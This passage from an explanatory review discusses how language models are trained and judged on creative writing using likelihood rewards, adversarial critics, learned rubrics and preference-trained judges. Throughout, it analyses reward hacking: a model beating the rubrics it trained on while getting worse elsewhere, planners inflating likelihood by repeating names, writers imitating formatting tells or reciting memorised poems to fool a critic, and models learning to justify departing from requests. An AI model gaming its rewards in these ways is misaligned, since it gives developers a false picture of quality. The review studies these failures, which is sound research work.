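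The search also hides errors in the inferred request. Suppose GPT-4o reads a stirring first page and infers a request for an adventure story, but the text is a quiet family drama. The best-scoring plan is then one that justifies the mismatch, perhaps by deciding that the user would prefer something subtler. This plan lowers perplexity as intended, but the fine-tuned model learns to justify departing from what people asked for.

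### DeepWriter's scores

Wang and colleagues tested the model on three writing benchmarks. LongBench-Write tests very long outputs, the part of HelloBench shown here tests continuations, and WritingBench covers six fields, including literature and the arts. The overall WritingBench figures are averages of the six published scores.

| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench | WritingBench, all fields | WritingBench, literature and arts |
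|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 87.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 82.6 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| – with initial plans, no search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| – without "hmm" and "wait" in the prompts | 87.0 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 62.0 |
| – without the 20,000 plans and their texts | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 | 57.7 |

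DeepWriter did well for its size, but all these scores came from language models acting as judges. Claude 3.7 judged LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and also got the highest score on both. LongWriter-8B, the main open competitor, uses an older base model.

The search added 3.8 points on WritingBench, which is decent evidence that choosing plans by lower perplexity yields more useful ones on average. The 9-point loss in the last row is harder to interpret because that model's training data left out the stories and essays as well as the plans. The experiments don't include a model trained on the same requests and texts without plans, which would have separated the two effects.

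Removing the thinking-aloud phrases lowered scores by 8.5 points in literature and the arts, but by at most 3.7 points in any other field. Wang and colleagues think the phrases encourage flexible thinking. That may be right, although it is odd that the phrases mattered more than the search did in literature and the arts.

### Rewarding plans that predict the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata also scored plans by how well they predict a known text, but their planner never receives that text. They bought 30 novels published in or after 2024, late enough that the models were unlikely to have memorised them, and used 22 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. To plan each chapter, the planner receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of earlier events, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a synopsis of the chapter to be planned.

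The synopsis comes from a study-guide website, so somebody wrote it after the chapter, which makes it much like an inferred instruction. On average, it is 7.4% as long as its chapter.

After reading all this, the planner reasons about the story and writes a detailed plan a. A frozen copy of the same model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the real chapter:

I = [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)] × 100

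The reward is 0 for an improvement I below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 for 1% up to 2%, and 1 for 2% or more. If a plan lowers perplexity from 20.0 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a later, contrastive version of this reward.

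The frozen model also wrote new chapters from the trained planner's plans. People who work in creative writing compared these with chapters produced in three other ways. The figures are estimated probabilities that a reader would prefer the trained planner's chapter:

| Compared with | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
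| Plans from the untrained model | 62.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| A model fine-tuned on the real chapters | 89.5% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 90.0% |

Each comparison rests on 20 judgements, so the 64.7% in the second row could easily be chance. The advantage over having no plan is more convincing. Oddly, readers preferred the planned chapters for their creativity and language, and saw almost no difference in plot or character, which planning ought to improve.

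Fine-tuning on the real chapters made the model worse, mainly because it began to repeat itself. Training on demonstrations had worked far better in the literary contest, but each model there was larger, imitated one author and wrote only a page. This model was small and was trained on about a thousand chapters from 22 books.

The reward is a weak guide to quality. Its rank correlation with readers' preferences was 0.33 over 60 comparisons. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to any generated one, so Gurung and Lapata dropped the real chapters from the comparisons.

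The planner can't copy a chapter it hasn't seen, but it can still raise the chapter's likelihood without planning well. In a chapter of 3,000 tokens, a 2% improvement is a total gain in log probability of about 61. A plan could achieve that by making a character's name 2.7 times as probable on each of 61 appearances. Repeating the names, tense and point of view might be enough. The 2% cap at least limits the problem, because larger improvements add no reward.

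If the synopsis is wrong, the reward penalizes plans that follow it. Suppose the synopsis mentions a wedding that isn't in the chapter. A plan that works out the wedding in detail makes the real chapter less probable and scores zero, whereas a vaguer plan may get half the maximum score.

### Training against a critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaced likelihood with a critic whose task is to distinguish human work from the model's. For the main writing test, GPT-5 inferred a short prompt for each of about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. One prompt is for "a poem about a child's fragmented memory of a father leaving" in intimate, sensory free verse.

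One Qwen2.5 model serves as both writer and critic. Given a prompt, the writer generates reasoning and then a poem. The critic receives the prompt, the new poem and the human one, and either picks which is the human's or declares a tie. The writer scores 1 if the critic picks its poem as the human's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic scores 1 for a correct choice and 0.5 for a tie on poetry, so choosing earns it more on average than declaring a tie if it would be right more than half the time.

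This idea and its problem are both old ones from image generation. The writer can cycle through tricks, returning to one when the critic no longer detects it. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues draw half the critic's examples from a store of all the writer's past attempts. In a mathematics experiment without the store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually judged everything a tie.

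GPT-5 judged the finished poems in two ways, with a score out of 100 and a direct comparison with the human poem:

| Training of the 7B model | Score | Preferred to the human poem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Likelihood of the human poem as reward | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the poems | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Preference training, human poem over the model's | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Critic | 77.3 | 25.0% |

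The critic was clearly the best of these methods, though GPT-5 still chose the human poem most of the time. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts, and no human readers took part. The score measures both how well a poem follows its prompt and its literary quality, so some of the gain may come from following the prompt more closely.

The likelihood reward barely helped, in contrast to Gurung and Lapata's result. One reason may be that the prompts differ in how much they reveal about the text. A synopsis, character notes and the previous chapter reveal a lot about the next chapter, so a good plan can make it noticeably more probable. A one-line prompt fits thousands of possible poems, so a sensible plan does little to predict the one somebody wrote. If this explanation is right, likelihood rewards depend heavily on detailed instructions. The baseline may also have been weak. Cai and colleagues tried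 two versions and reported the better one, but the formula they print for one of them has a minimum value that nearly any full-length poem would hit, so good and bad plans would score the same.

Mathematics answers can be verified, so they provide a test of the critic. On a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, training against the critic gave 54.4% accuracy, close to the 57.7% from training with a real checker. On harder, general mathematics, the 7B model reached 57.5% with the critic and 66.2% with the checker. But the known solution to a mathematics problem contains the right answer, so the critic can use it as an answer key, which it can't do with a human poem.

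Cai and colleagues had the 7B critic choose among many attempts in a knockout tournament. Accuracy on the general mathematics problems rose from 57.5% to 68.4%, so the critic was good at finding the best solution. It was apparently not good at finding the best poem, since the poems' win rate stayed at 25.0% and their average score rose only slightly.

Poetry training was also less stable, with both rewards oscillating. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training and that its criteria are hard to extract.

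The writer is trained to make its poems look human, and it can do this without making them better. If the human poems have old spellings, stray page formatting or a certain kind of title, the critic can use these to identify them, and the writer gains by copying them. Reciting a memorised poem would also work. Even a writer that imitated the collection perfectly would produce poems only as good, on average, as the ones in it.

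A wrong prompt gives the critic another way to tell which text is human. If GPT-5 writes a prompt for a sonnet but the human poem is in free verse, the critic can pick out the human poem because it doesn't follow the prompt. After enough such cases, the critic learns to associate not following the prompt with human work, and the writer is then rewarded for not following it.

### Scoring criteria learned from human text

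Developers often have a model score writing against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. This is easier to inspect than a critic's choice, but somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used human text to decide. (This Li is not the Li who led the Humpback work, although both teams were at Meta.)

The researchers first removed one section from each of a set of well-written research papers and had models write replacements of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared the replacements with the originals and preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the replacements scored higher every time. Training a model to satisfy these judges would push its writing further from the human originals.

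Li and colleagues therefore trained the rubric writer. It works from a *meta-prompt*, a set of general instructions for writing a rubric for any given paper. They measured a meta-prompt by the gap it produces:

gap = average score of the human texts − average score of the model's texts

Another model, Kimi-K2.6, proposed a revision of the meta-prompt based on its gap and the cases where it had failed. Kimi-K2.6's instructions were to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On five held-out validation papers, the gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76 within five rounds.

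The early rubrics were checklists of the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded a section for cramming in the whole paper. Later rubrics rewarded selection, concision and keeping to the section's purpose. These criteria are sensible, and the checklists had plausibly missed them.

The method assumes that the human text is better. Li and colleagues tested this by applying the learned rubrics to human papers of different quality. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39, middling ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. Rubrics that only detected human writing would have given about the same gap for all three groups.

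### What happened when the model trained on the rubrics

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B by reinforcement learning, with a larger Qwen model applying the rubrics. After the first round, they built a second set of rubrics around the trained model's remaining faults and trained again. They kept a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 applied the rubrics in the tests, with scores scaled so that the human original gets 10:

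| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The second row is a clear case of gaming. The model beat the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on, but it got much worse on the second set and made no progress on the third. Training on two sets worked better. The final model scored 9.6 on the third set, which Li and colleagues had designed to expose the trained model's weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger system in general, got the same score.

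For stories, the model continued public-domain books from the middle of a scene. The request was the real text up to that point, so no labeller had to infer anything. Li and colleagues also left out passages that a model could recite. After one round, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above Claude Opus 5's 6.8. But this test used the same rubrics as the training and changed only the judge, and the paper-writing results show how misleading that can be. The better evidence is a blind comparison in which the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases. For sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model's version by 16 to 2. These margins are large, but the judges had developed the method themselves.

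Simple counts show some of what the rubrics missed. Sentences in the human stories averaged 17 words. The model's averaged 13 before training and 27 after. The trained model also used semicolons about one and a half times as often as the human authors, exaggerating the style of older literary prose. Adding a small program that rewards human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. Without a word limit, models also wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it.

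Li and colleagues also tried training the writer and rubric writer at the same time, rewarding the rubric writer for the score gap between human text and the writer's latest attempts. The gap collapsed, meaning that the rubrics could no longer separate the two. On the fixed story rubrics, however, the resulting model scored 6.0, against 10 for the human texts and 8.2 for the model trained in separate stages. Closing the gap is the goal in principle, since it can mean that the writer has no detectable faults left, but here it seems to reflect, at least partly, the rubric writer's failure to find the faults that remained. Once the gap is zero, the rubric writer gets no training signal, however much better the human text still is.

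The judge that applies the rubrics can fail in the same way. With learned rubrics for stories, Qwen3.5-27B still scored machine-written continuations above the human ones, while three stronger judges did not. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the writer's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, which Li and colleagues attributed partly to a judge that was too weak.

Showing the rubric writer the hidden human text widened the gap from 1.79 to 2.49 with GPT-5.6 as judge, but it moves the text closer to being an answer key. A rubric writer who has seen the boat passage might give a point for the tide table.

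If developers used this method with an inferred instruction instead of a real preceding text, a wrong instruction would cause a problem. The model's text would follow the instruction well and the human text would not, so the easiest way to rank the human text higher would be to drop the criterion about following instructions.

### Benchmarks built backward from human texts

HoWToBench, a writing benchmark from April 2026, also derives its instructions from human texts, so every test prompt has at least one human answer.

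Errors in instructions matter more in a benchmark than in training data, where a bad pair is one among thousands. If a benchmark scores new writing by comparing it with the human text, a wrong instruction lowers the score of every model that follows it. If a judge reads only the instruction and the new writing, the same error may do no more than make the prompt odd. An instruction that leaks parts of the human text makes the test easier. Models may also have memorised the human text, which would help them most when their writing is compared with it.

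### Judges that need no reference

Other researchers have trained judges on people's preferences, without a known text for each request. In *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues used pairs of human-written Reddit stories that answered the same prompt, taking upvotes as a sign of which readers preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with readers on 73% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%.

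*Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a trained judge that compares two pieces of writing for reinforcement learning. During training, one of the model's attempts is chosen at random to replace the human reference, and the judge compares the model's other attempts with it. Wang and colleagues point out that the judge's training data is private.

These judges avoid the central weakness of a reference text because they don't penalize a story for taking a completely different approach. They also don't need inferred instructions, since people wrote the Reddit prompts before the stories. If a developer gave such a judge a badly inferred prompt, the judge would score how well the new story answered that prompt, and the original text's poor fit with the prompt wouldn't affect the score.

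These judges are limited by whose taste they learn. Upvotes come from whoever reads the forum, and in the literary contest general readers and experts wanted quite different things. A judge that is right on 78% of pairs also makes many errors, and reinforcement learning tends to find them. The 78% applies to stories by people who weren't trying to please the judge. After thousands of training steps against the judge, a model may write the kind of stories it gets wrong.
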